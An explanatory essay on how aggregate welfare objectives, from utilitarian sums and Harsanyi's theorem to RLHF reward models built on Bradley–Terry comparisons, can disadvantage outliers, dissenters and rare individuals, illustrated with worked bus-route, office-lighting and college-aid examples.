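# How aggregate welfare objectives treat outliers, dissenters and rare individuals

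## What is an aggregate welfare objective, and who counts as an outlier?

An aggregate welfare objective is a goal that scores an outcome by how a whole population fares rather than any one person. Health services pursue one when they rank treatments by total years of life gained, and AI developers pursue one when they train a model towards the pooled ratings of many people. Some critics, many of them in disability research, argue that such goals work against anyone who is unlike most others. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard, makes a version of this criticism. It defines "statistical discrimination" as the negative effect of statistical reasoning on people far from the average in the data, and adds that proportional representation in the data cannot fix the problem. Most of the terms needed to test that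 claim come from welfare economics.

### Adding up welfare

Utility is a number for how well an outcome suits one person. If uᵢ is the utility of person i, the most common aggregate objective is the weighted sum

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where the weight wᵢ fixes how much person i's utility counts. With equal weights, W is the classical utilitarian total. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this form for an AI model whose decisions affect many people, and they measure each person's utility as the gain over choosing at random between the options on offer. Their warrant for the form is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a social ranking obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory, and suppose it is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual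 is. Then it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The theorem does not specify the weights, but they matter a lot, and a developer who accepts the default weights is still making a choice. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback a developer should collect on a limited budget, and shows that suitable weights can direct the budget towards the needs of a chosen subgroup. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and max-min (judging an outcome by its worst-off person) as rules with different normative priorities.

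People tend to confuse different welfare aggregates, and a small example shows how they differ. A bus line has five regular riders. Four are commuters who want the direct route. The fifth, Nadia, uses a wheelchair and can board only at a stop with a ramp, which is on a detour. Each rider scores a trip from 0 (useless) to 6 (ideal).

| Route | Each commuter | Nadia | Sum | Average | Votes | Expected loss per trip |
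|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 24 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The direct route wins a majority vote, because a ballot records which route a rider prefers but not by how much. The detour has the higher sum, because the commuters lose one point each and Nadia gains five. It also has the higher average, since the average is the sum divided by the number of riders. The sum and the average always rank options the same way when the population is fixed, but they can disagree when it changes. Suppose a longer detour would bring in a sixth rider, who scores the trip at 2, without changing anyone else's score. The total rises from 25 to 27, but the average falls from 5.0 to 4.5, so an operator whose bonus depends on average satisfaction has a reason not to pick up that rider.

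Expected loss is the average shortfall from the ideal, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The four commuters each travel five days a week and Nadia travels once, which makes 21 trips. On the direct route the only shortfall is Nadia's 6 points, so the expected loss is 6/21, or about 0.29 a trip. On the detour every trip falls short by 1, so the expected loss is 1. The direct route now has a much lower expected loss, although nobody's score has changed, because the calculation weights riders by how often they travel. Each commuter has a weight of 5/21 and Nadia has a weight of 1/21.

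Averages have this effect in software too. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), a guidance document written to support the Canadian standard, points out that common cases contribute most to an overall performance score. A hiring tool can therefore score well on average but do badly for a disabled applicant with gaps in their employment record.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its deployed AI model Claude to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and asking which response would be best across all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are curious or worried about safety, the facts are easy to find, and Claude should probably answer. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender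 in a million could use the answer to harm others. This is an informal version of expected loss, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. The document also lists fair treatment of individuals and protection of vulnerable groups among the values to weigh, so it does not set a purely aggregate objective.

A sum also requires more information than a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a person's ranking of the options doesn't show how strong their preferences are, and that adding utilities makes sense only if different people's gains are measured on a common scale. If we divide Nadia's two scores by ten, to 0 and 0.5, she still prefers the detour, but the totals become 24 for the direct route and 20.5 for the detour, which reverses the result. How far a common scale can be justified depends on how we define welfare. The encyclopedia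 considers the comparison harder to defend for felt pleasure, which only the person who has it can experience, than for resources.

### How ratings become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of shaping a language model's behaviour after its initial training, builds an aggregate objective out of people's judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. First, paid annotators compare possible answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Second, if several annotators judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements into a single verdict or a percentage. Third, a separate model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a numerical score, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other (usually using the Bradley–Terry model).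 Fourth, further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to another. The reward model also extends the judgements of a few annotators on a sample of prompts to prompts that nobody rated and users who were never asked.

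Nobody in this process writes down W or chooses the weights. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that pooled comparisons yield a score that can behave like a hidden social welfare function rather than a neutral "human preference", with effective weights that depend on who supplied the labels and how the training fits them. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. This does little damage when the question is whether a sum is correct, but it matters more when people want different things. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the finding that RLHF can give minority groups too little weight. Coyne adds that the right treatment of disagreement depends on the annotators' role. A stray answer is an error if their job is to apply the designers'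 own preferences to new cases, but if they are there as evidence of what a population wants, the spread of answers is what the developer set out to measure.

### Outliers, dissenters and rare individuals

An outlier is a person whose traits or needs lie far from those of most people in the data, so whether someone is an outlier depends on the dataset. A man 2.1 metres tall is an outlier in the data used to design airline seats but unremarkable in the records of a basketball league. OCAD University describes an outlier in AI as someone whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples from which a model learned.

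Jutta Treviranus directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre and chaired the committee behind the Canadian standard. In *The tyranny of the average*, an opinion piece in University Affairs, Treviranus describes decades of asking people what they need to thrive. On a plot of the answers, four-fifths of the points crowd into the middle fifth of the space, and the rest are spread thinly around them. The essay gives no sample size or method, so the figures are best read as an illustration. The standard, the OCAD specification and the essay come from an overlapping circle of people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The plot still shows how outliers can be far from one another as well as from the centre, and so need not form a group with shared needs that a designer could study and serve.

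A dissenter is a person whose preferences or judgements differ from the majority's. Someone can be average in height, age and health and still be a dissenter, for example as the only colleague who wants the office at 17 degrees. People dissent on particular questions, and nearly everyone is in the minority on at least one.

A rare individual has a combination of traits so uncommon that no group statistic describes that person well. An example is a deaf baker who works nights and has coeliac disease. If each of three traits occurs in one person in a hundred, and they occur independently, the combination occurs in one person in a million. A dataset of 100,000 people will probably contain nobody like that, even if the sample is perfectly proportional. The Canadian standard is well supported on this point. OCAD University makes the same point about people for whom there is not enough data to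 compute meaningful statistics, and a July 2026 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog quotes a warning by Guo and colleagues that AI techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data includes them.

The standard overgeneralizes, though, when it calls statistical reasoning "inaccurate or wrong" for people who are not statistically average. A formula that sets a drug dose by body weight can suit a very heavy patient if the relation between weight and dose still holds at that weight. Statistical reasoning becomes unreliable far from the average when the pattern changes there, or when there is too little data to tell whether it does.

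One person can be an outlier, a dissenter and a rare individual at once. Nadia is an outlier because her needs are far from those of the other riders, and a dissenter because she votes against them. If she also travels with an oxygen cylinder and speaks a language that the driver doesn't know and the ticket machine doesn't offer, she is a rare individual too, and no statistic about wheelchair users will describe her journey.

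### Outweighed, mismeasured, wrongly flagged

Suppose the detour costs each commuter two points instead of one. Each commuter then scores it at 4, Nadia still scores it at 5, and the total is 21 against 24 for the direct route. The operator has counted everyone's interests correctly, but Nadia is left at the kerb because the commuters' combined loss from the detour outweighs her gain. More data about her would only confirm the result. A different objective could change it, such as one that guarantees every rider a minimum or gives her utility a weight above 1.6. A new option could also change it, such as a ramp on the direct route, which would end the conflict.

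Under the original scores, the detour should win. But if the operator never asked Nadia anything and guessed her benefit from her single weekly trip, it might enter 0.5 instead of the true value of 5. She would lose again, this time because her benefit was mismeasured. Giving her extra weight would be a poor fix, because it would take a weight above 8 to make up for the error, and an operator that knew enough to pick that weight would know enough to correct the figure. It would be better to ask her, or to find a better source than trip counts. Mismeasurement has many causes. A contribution to a workshop of the W3C, the web's main standards body, mentions people who leave no digital traces, inaccurate proxies, and unusual data that someone deletes as noise to improve a system's performance.

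The third way Nadia can lose is through the operator's software for detecting stolen travel passes, which is separate from the choice of route. Her card shows one trip a week and long pauses at the gate, which match no ordinary pattern, and an inspector confiscates it. She has been wrongly flagged, meaning that a screening system has treated a harmless person as a suspected case. She cannot board even if the detour is running and her utility is recorded exactly. Remedies for wrongful flagging are mostly procedural: a stricter threshold, a second check before anyone acts, an appeal that works within the day, or a milder consequence. Treviranus gives exam-proctoring software as a real example, since it flags divergent behaviour as suspicious.

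These remedies are not interchangeable, and they can conflict. Measuring unusual people better usually means collecting more data about them, which gives a screening system more to flag as unusual. OCAD University warns that adding data to correct disparities may fail and may also place a disproportionate privacy burden on the communities concerned.

These kinds of loss can be hard to tell apart. A chemistry teacher who asks Claude a high-risk question and gets a refusal may feel accused. But when Claude declines a request that is almost always benign, Anthropic wants it to make clear that this user is probably not malicious. Under that policy, the teacher's interest is outweighed by the harm that a few other people sending the same question could do. If Claude had concluded that the teacher was dangerous, the teacher would have been wrongly flagged. A more careful reading of the evidence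 could help correct that mistake, but it would not reduce the harm the other senders could do.

### What exactly is the question?

The charge that aggregate objectives penalise deviation can be a criticism of the objective itself, of its inputs, or of how people use its output. To tell these apart, we can imagine a system that has the true utility of every person under every option, and whose output nobody uses to accuse or screen anyone. If unusual people still do worse because they are unusual, the objective is at fault. If correcting the utilities removes the harm, the inputs were at fault, and if stopping the accusations removes it, the use was at fault.

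In W = Σ wᵢuᵢ, a person's traits matter only through that person's utility and weight. The formula has no term for distance from the average. People who are few, or whose needs take many resources to meet, might still lose out in the sum, but that has to be argued. The W3C workshop text separates data gaps and biased algorithms from a "much more fundamental" bias in statistical methods themselves, and the Canadian standard likewise places the problem in statistical reasoning. But when a statistical method smooths away rare cases, the error is in the estimate of uᵢ, and it would also distort the results of a rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off.

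A fourth case stands apart from being outweighed, mismeasured or wrongly flagged. Some objectives name deviation as a cost. In symbols, the goal becomes

W − λ Σ dᵢ

where dᵢ is person i's distance from some norm and λ is a positive price on each unit of distance. Such an objective penalises difference by construction, even when the difference harms nobody and every measurement is accurate. Workplace monitors that punish departures from an optimal pattern, another of Treviranus's examples, belong here.

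A milder version of this occurs in RLHF. Coyne reports that when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, they applied a soft cut-off to would-be annotators who agreed with the designers less than 75 per cent of the time. They said openly that they wanted to align the model to their own preferences. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not filter annotators by agreement that year. The InstructGPT cut-off was not part of the reward, but it counted against dissenters before their comparisons could reach the training data. A rule like this should be either removed or justified, and the harm it does is not evidence about what a plain sum or average would do.

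## Does adding up welfare in itself work against people who differ?

Unusual people can lose even when a planner knows everyone's true utilities and picks the option with the largest total. The question is whether they lose because they are unusual. Philosophers have mostly argued about a slightly different question, whether it is right to add up different people's gains and losses at all, but their examples are relevant here too.

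### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Utilitarians added up welfare for a long time without giving a reason for it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took the adding for granted, and John Harsanyi was the first to argue for it convincingly. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is about prospects, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, such as an operation that works nine times in ten. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version it has three premises:

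- Each person's ranking of prospects, from better to worse for that person, obeys the axioms of expected-utility theory. The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of prospects, to contain no cycles, to stay the same when we mix an equal chance of some third prospect into both sides, and to let us balance a better outcome against a worse one by adjusting their probabilities.
- The overall moral ranking obeys the same axioms.
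- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this ex-ante Pareto.

We can therefore choose a utility scale for each person so that one prospect is better overall exactly when its total expected utility is higher.

The proof depends mostly on one step. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In the first prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by ex-ante Pareto the two prospects are equally good. Let x be the moral value of both getting the fruit they like, p the value of only Ann getting it and q the value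 of only Bob getting it, and let the value of both getting coconuts be zero. The first prospect is worth 0.5x and the second 0.5p + 0.5q, so x = p + q, which means the value of Ann's apple doesn't depend on how Bob is doing. Someone who cares about inequality may object that the two prospects aren't equally good, because the second guarantees that one person goes without good fruit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who reject ex-ante Pareto for uncertain prospects but keep it for certain outcomes.

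The theorem does not fix the weights. Under Harsanyi's original condition about indifference, which Mongin (1994) calls the Pareto-indifference rule, they need not be positive, so Nadia, the wheelchair user in the bus example, could have a weight of zero. The stronger premise above excludes zero but allows 0.001. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can compare Nadia's well-being with a commuter's, and the theorem gives no way to do this.

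Harsanyi thought that equal weights followed from a second argument, about an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, quotes his claim that such an observer would maximise the "arithmetical mean" of everyone's utilities. The observer has to imagine having each person's tastes and traits as well as their circumstances. Imagining being Nadia includes imagining needing a ramp, so an observer who imagined having a commuter's needs instead of hers would be doing the exercise wrongly.

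Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being and could, for example, be its square root. Two people with 5 units of well-being each would then have a total utility of about 4.5, compared with 3.2 if one had 10 units and the other had none, so adding up utilities would favour the worse off. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no single precise quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, so there was no independent quantity that Harsanyi failed to measure. On Greaves's view the dispute is about words, but it still makes a practical difference which number a planner adds up.

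### Ninety small gains and ten large losses

An equally weighted sum is anonymous, meaning that the ranking of the options stays the same if two people swap their utilities under every option. A person with more at stake has more influence on the total, however unusual that person is.

Suppose the owner of an office with 100 workers considers brighter lighting. Ninety workers would like it and gain 0.1 units of welfare each, while the other ten would get headaches and lose 1 each. The workers would vote for the new lights by 90 to 10, but total welfare would fall by 1, so an owner who wanted to maximize it would keep the old ones. The total would be the same if the ten all had different medical conditions, which helps outliers who differ from one another as much as they differ from the average.

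The result depends on the numbers, though:

| Who gains and who loses | Total gains | Total losses | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 gain 0.1, 10 lose 1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 90 gain 0.1, 10 lose 0.8 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| 99 gain 0.1, 1 loses 1 | 9.9 | 1 | +8.9 |
| 990 gain 0.1, 10 lose 1 | 99 | 10 | +89 |

If each loser would lose ten times what each other person would gain, adding up welfare favors the losers only when they make up more than one-eleventh of the population, so a single worker with headaches loses out in any workplace of more than eleven people.

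Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that picking one person at random and doing what that person wants can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the welfare that maximizing total welfare would. This can happen when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They add that their four sets of real preferences generally do not have this structure, so the result shows that maximizing total welfare can prevent such a loss, but not how often it does.

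Adding up welfare can also favour an outlier at everyone else's expense. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from any resource than other people do. Suppose a town has 100 hours of a carer's time to share among 100 residents. Each of 99 residents gains 1 unit of utility per hour, while one gains 5 per hour, however many hours they receive. Equal shares produce a total of 104. Giving all 100 hours to the one resident produces 500, so a planner who maximises the total leaves everyone else with no care. The case is extreme, because real people's gains usually shrink as they receive more.

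### Should different people's losses be added up?

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" because it applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. Someone may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person has both the pain and the relief. But when Nadia stays at the kerb so that four commuters get home sooner, nobody compensates her for the loss.

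R. M. Hare, quoted at length in the blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), replied that equal concern for people just means giving equal weight to their interests, and that a sum does this. Hare seems right that a sum counts nobody for less than anyone else. His reply does less to meet the complaint about compensation, since Nadia can agree that the planner gave her interests equal weight and still point out that she got nothing for her loss. Her complaint would be just as good if she were average in every way. It bears on unusual people because they are more likely to be in the minority.

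In a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to go. Scanlon expects readers to think that Jones should be rescued at once, however many people are watching. But if the extra hour lowers Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.001, waiting gives the higher total once more than a million people are watching. Bertram doubted, half jokingly, that most people share Scanlon's conviction. Jones is an ordinary man in an unlucky place, so a large enough crowd can outweigh even a person who isn't unusual.

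In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) describes six people who will die without a drug. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. David is an outlier because he needs five times the usual dose. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people on the other side.

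Taurek's reason is that an outcome is always worse for someone. The five's deaths are worse for each of them, and David's is worse for David, but Taurek denies that five deaths are simply worse than one. No one suffers the total, just as many people's minor headaches don't "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine." Taurek also points out that David would wrong nobody by keeping the drug if he owned it, and concludes that a third party may take David's side as well. Tossing a coin is a generous way to treat someone whose need is unusual and takes a lot to meet, but it saves fewer people on average. With five people on the other side, it saves an expected three people instead of five, and with fifty, it saves about 24 fewer than giving them the drug would.

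Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission to save himself is a permission to favour *himself*, which a stranger handing out the drug doesn't have. On sums of suffering that nobody feels, Parfit observed that we say fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, although that person never feels all fifty at once. If that makes sense, it also makes sense to say it of fifty headaches spread across fifty people. I think this answers the charge that such sums are meaningless. It doesn't answer Rawls's objection that a gain to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another.

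Parfit also offered a different explanation for why one large harm seems to matter more than many small ones. We may be giving priority to whoever would be worst off. To separate the two ideas, Parfit asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. The single person faces the larger harm but would not end up worse off than the others. Anyone who hesitates here is probably moved by concern for the worst off, not by an objection to adding up welfare itself.

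Comparing people one at a time has its own problems. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) gives Tom, Dick and Harriet utilities of (1, 2, 3) in one outcome and (3, 1, 2) in another. A rule that follows the largest individual stake favours the second, because Tom gains 2 while the others lose 1 each, even though the outcomes contain the same numbers and so seem equally good. The same rule ranks (2, 3, 1) above (3, 1, 2), because Dick gains 2, and (1, 2, 3) above (2, 3, 1), because Harriet does, so it ranks the three outcomes in a cycle. Taurek did not adopt this rule, but *Don’t Count on Taurek* argues that his own position also leads to inconsistent choices.

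### Limited aggregation

Some philosophers want to add up claims in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements, that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, and that we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is meant to explain both. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the principle in steps. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We then add up the relevant claims on each side and ignore the rest.

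If the cut-off is one-fifth and we ignore how well off people are to begin with, gains of 0.1 in the office are too small to count against losses of 1. The workers with headaches therefore win even if 990 others like the new lights, and a single worker with headaches would win too. This protects rare individuals who have a lot at stake, but not in moderate conflicts. In the version of the bus example where the detour takes 2 points from each commuter and gives Nadia 5, the commuters' claims are relevant, and their total of 8 outweighs hers. David isn't protected either, because the other five also stand to lose their lives, and together their claims outweigh his.

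The cut-off needs a justification. Hart reports in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that Voorhoeve has offered one justification, which is that nobody is permitted to prefer saving their own finger to saving a stranger's life, and a claim that its owner is not permitted to press should not count against the stranger. This explains why there is a limit but not exactly where it lies.

Hart regards a dilemma due to Joe Horton as the biggest problem for limited aggregation. The first half is that strengthening the winning side more than the losing side can make the losing side win. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least two-fifths as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. One side has 100 people with claims of strength 3, and the other has 60 people with claims of strength 4. All the claims count, so the first side wins by 300 to 240. Now two people with claims of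 10 join the first side, and one person with a claim of 9 joins the second. The claims of 3 drop out because they are less than two-fifths of 9, while the claims of 4 stay in because they are exactly two-fifths of 10. The second side now wins by 249 to 20, although the first side gained more claims and stronger ones. Views that avoid this result face the other half of the dilemma, in which merging two losing groups and merging two winning groups can reverse the outcome. Hart argues that limited aggregation can survive both halves. Even so, someone with a modest unusual need could not predict whether it would count, because that depends on the strongest claim on the other side.

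### The choice of scale decides who wins

All these examples began with numbers that someone had already put on a common scale. Preferences alone do not determine the unit of that scale, even when they include how each person would gamble between the options.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes measuring welfare in units of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this method, more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement. Someone who notices fine differences would therefore be given more weight than someone whose feelings are coarser.

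Another approach uses only the statistics of each person's preferences. Range normalisation sets everyone's best option to 1 and worst option to 0. Variance normalisation rescales each person's utilities to have the same spread around that person's average. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for variance normalisation on the grounds that it gives everyone "equal say". The paper's detailed arguments are about weighing rival moral theories, but it treats weighing people as formally the same problem.

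There are ten possible bus routes, and each rider regards a route as either fine or useless. Three commuters are happy with any of five direct routes and dislike the other five. Two wheelchair users can board on only one route, which is not direct.

| | Three commuters | Two wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable routes | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gap between good and bad, by range | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation on the 0–1 scale | 0.5 | 0.3 |
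| Gap between good and bad, by variance | 2 | 3.33 |
| Group's total stake, by range | 3 | 2 |
| Group's total stake, by variance | 6 | 6.67 |

A direct route wins by 3 to 2 under range normalisation, but the accessible route wins by 6.67 to 6 under variance normalisation, even though no preference has changed. Variance normalisation gives more weight to a person who cares about one rare option and is indifferent among the rest, while range normalisation ignores how the options between a person's best and worst are distributed.

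Variance normalisation does not always favour minorities. If the wheelchair users could board on any of five routes and the commuters cared only about a single express, the commuters would lead by 10 to 4 under variance normalisation, compared with 3 to 2 under range normalisation. A person's weight depends on the shape of their preferences, and also on irrelevant options. Adding ten routes that suit nobody to the original list raises the wheelchair users' individual weight from 1.67 times a commuter's to almost twice. To avoid this effect of irrelevant options, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends normalising over every option a person might ever face, though it acknowledges that this is much harder in practice. A post on the same research, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, adds that people can sometimes gain by lying about their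 preferences under any method of this kind, unless one party dictates the result or the method sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than another.

Both methods also discard real differences in how much people have at stake. The office has only two options, old lights and new, so range and variance normalisation give the same result, with an equal gap between the better and worse option for every worker. Before normalisation, the old lights won because each of the ten people with headaches had ten times as much at stake as each of the others. After it, the ten lose by 90 to 10, as they would in a vote. Normalisation also limits the influence of a utility monster, which the normalisation paper mentions as a possible fairness reason for using it. A planner who wants severe needs to count for more has to make some comparison of how much different people have at stake, and so accept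 some risk of utility monsters.

### When does a correct sum disfavour unusual people?

Suppose k unusual people would each gain g from an option that costs m other people ℓ each. The option raises the total when kg > mℓ, or equivalently when

g/ℓ > m/k

so the ratio of the stakes has to exceed the ratio of the numbers. When an adjustment affects few other people, or costs them almost nothing, even one person with a unique need can win easily. A large-print form for one applicant is an example. The hard cases are decisions that everyone has to share, such as a route, a temperature or a single set of answers from an AI model. There a person who is one in a thousand needs a stake more than 999 times as large as each of the others'. People with common needs rarely face this, because thousands of others press the same claim. Needs that use up a lot of resources are also at a disadvantage, as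 David's was, while the utility monster has the opposite advantage.

There is some evidence from real preferences that maximising total welfare in a shared decision can leave dissenters worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers, and computed the model that would maximise the sum of their utilities. Some of these people would be worse off with that model than with one that chose between answers at random. The maximising model follows the weighted average of everyone's preferences, so people benefit to the extent that their own preferences align with that average. Someone who wants what most people want, only much more strongly, does very well, while dissenters lose. The researchers described each answer by 15 features and assumed that utility is a weighted sum of them, so the estimated losses are approximate.

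Losing occasionally is not much of a grievance, and maximizing total welfare can benefit everyone if the losers keep changing. Suppose a group of 100 people faces 100 decisions, each of which lowers one person's welfare by 0.5 and raises everyone else's by 0.01. Every decision raises the total by 0.49. If each person loses once, everyone finishes 0.49 ahead. If the same person loses every time, that person finishes 50 behind and the others gain 1 each. The total gain is 49 in both cases, so a planner who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer that people take turns losing. People who differ from the majority on many questions at once are the most likely to lose repeatedly.

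## What goes wrong when welfare is inferred from ratings and votes?

The calculations so far started from a known utility for each person. AI developers don't have these numbers, so they have to infer how much answers matter to people from records of which of two answers they picked. This can go wrong for small groups with a lot at stake, even when every rater is honest and the developer has unlimited data.

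### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose partly at random, and less randomly when they care more. A person whose utilities for answers x and y are u(x) and u(y) picks x with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one-half when the two answers are equally good. The number β measures how consistently people choose. Everyone chooses at random when β is 0, and as β becomes very large, everyone picks the answer they like better, however slight the difference.

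Standard RLHF fits one set of utilities to everybody's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, keep the formula but give each user their own utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. To give a sense of β's scale, they note that β is about 4.6 if a user would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time.

The randomness in people's choices indicates how strong their preferences are. Someone who picks tea over coffee 95 times in 100 cares more about the choice than someone who picks it 51 times. But careless or difficult choices can produce the same pattern as a weak preference, and the model cannot separate them. A rater whose hand tremor makes them hit the wrong button four times in ten looks nearly indifferent, however much the answer matters to them.

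### Why strong preferences count for too little

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so once a person strongly prefers one answer, caring even more hardly changes how they choose. With β = 5, increasing the gap between two answers from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of picking the better one from 50 to 62 per cent, but increasing it from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance only from 98.9 to 99.3 per cent.

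*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer something else. A few depend on the information to see how they could afford college.

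To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that 90 per cent of users prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, by 0.1. The other 10 per cent prefer answer B, which includes it, by 1. Average welfare favours B, by 0.10 to 0.09. With β = 5, the choices look like this:

| | High-income users (90%) | Low-income users (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 0.1 in favour of A | 1 in favour of B |
| Chance of picking A | 62.2% | 0.7% |
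| Distance from an even split | 12.2 points towards A | 49.3 points towards B |

Answer A wins 0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.007, or about 56 per cent, of the pooled comparisons. A low-income student has ten times as much at stake as a high-income one but moves the pooled result only four times as far. A bigger stake would not help low-income students, because A would still win about 56 per cent even if they never picked it.

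The size of the error depends on β:

| β | A's share of pooled comparisons | Pooled winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.9% | B |
| 2 | 50.7% | A |
| 5 | 56.1% | A |
| 20 | 79.3% | A |
| Very large | 90% | A |

The curve is almost a straight line near its centre, where σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. When β is small, every user's choices fall on that part of the curve, and A's share is about 1/2 + (β/4)(0.09 − 0.10). Adding up choices then gives the same ranking as adding up welfare, so the error vanishes as β approaches 0. In this example the ranking becomes wrong once β passes about 1.2. As choices become deterministic, the pooled result approaches a headcount, which is the majority vote of the bus example. But a small β also makes B's lead small. With β = 0.5, a developer would need about a million comparisons to be reasonably sure the lead was not due to chance.

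*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same bias as a set of weights. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, pooled reward learning recovers an average of users' preferences, weighted by the typical variance of each user's choices. Users who waver get a high weight, and those who are almost certain get a weight near zero. In the paper's example, 70 per cent of users gain 1 from an option and 30 per cent lose M. The learned reward favours the option however large M is.

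The curve discounts strong preferences, whoever holds them. If the low-income students preferred B by only 0.1 and the others preferred A by 1, A would win both on welfare and in the pooled count. The curve hurts a minority only when its preferences are strong enough that it would have won if utilities had been summed correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since catering to the most extreme preferences in a population could be dangerous. The flat ends of the curve limit the weight a utility monster's preferences can get, but they also limit the weight given to a student who cannot otherwise pay for college.

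### Pooled RLHF ranks answers by Borda score

With more than two answers, the pooled winner depends on how each answer does against all the others. An answer's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

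The reason lies in how training sets the scores. Let r(a) be the reward for answer a and p(a,b) the observed share of people who prefer a to b. Training adjusts the rewards until, for every answer a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a,b)

where both sums run over all the alternatives b. The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number that people gave it. Since the left side rises with r(a), an answer that wins more often overall must end up with a higher reward. How strongly people felt affects the reward only through those wins. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show.

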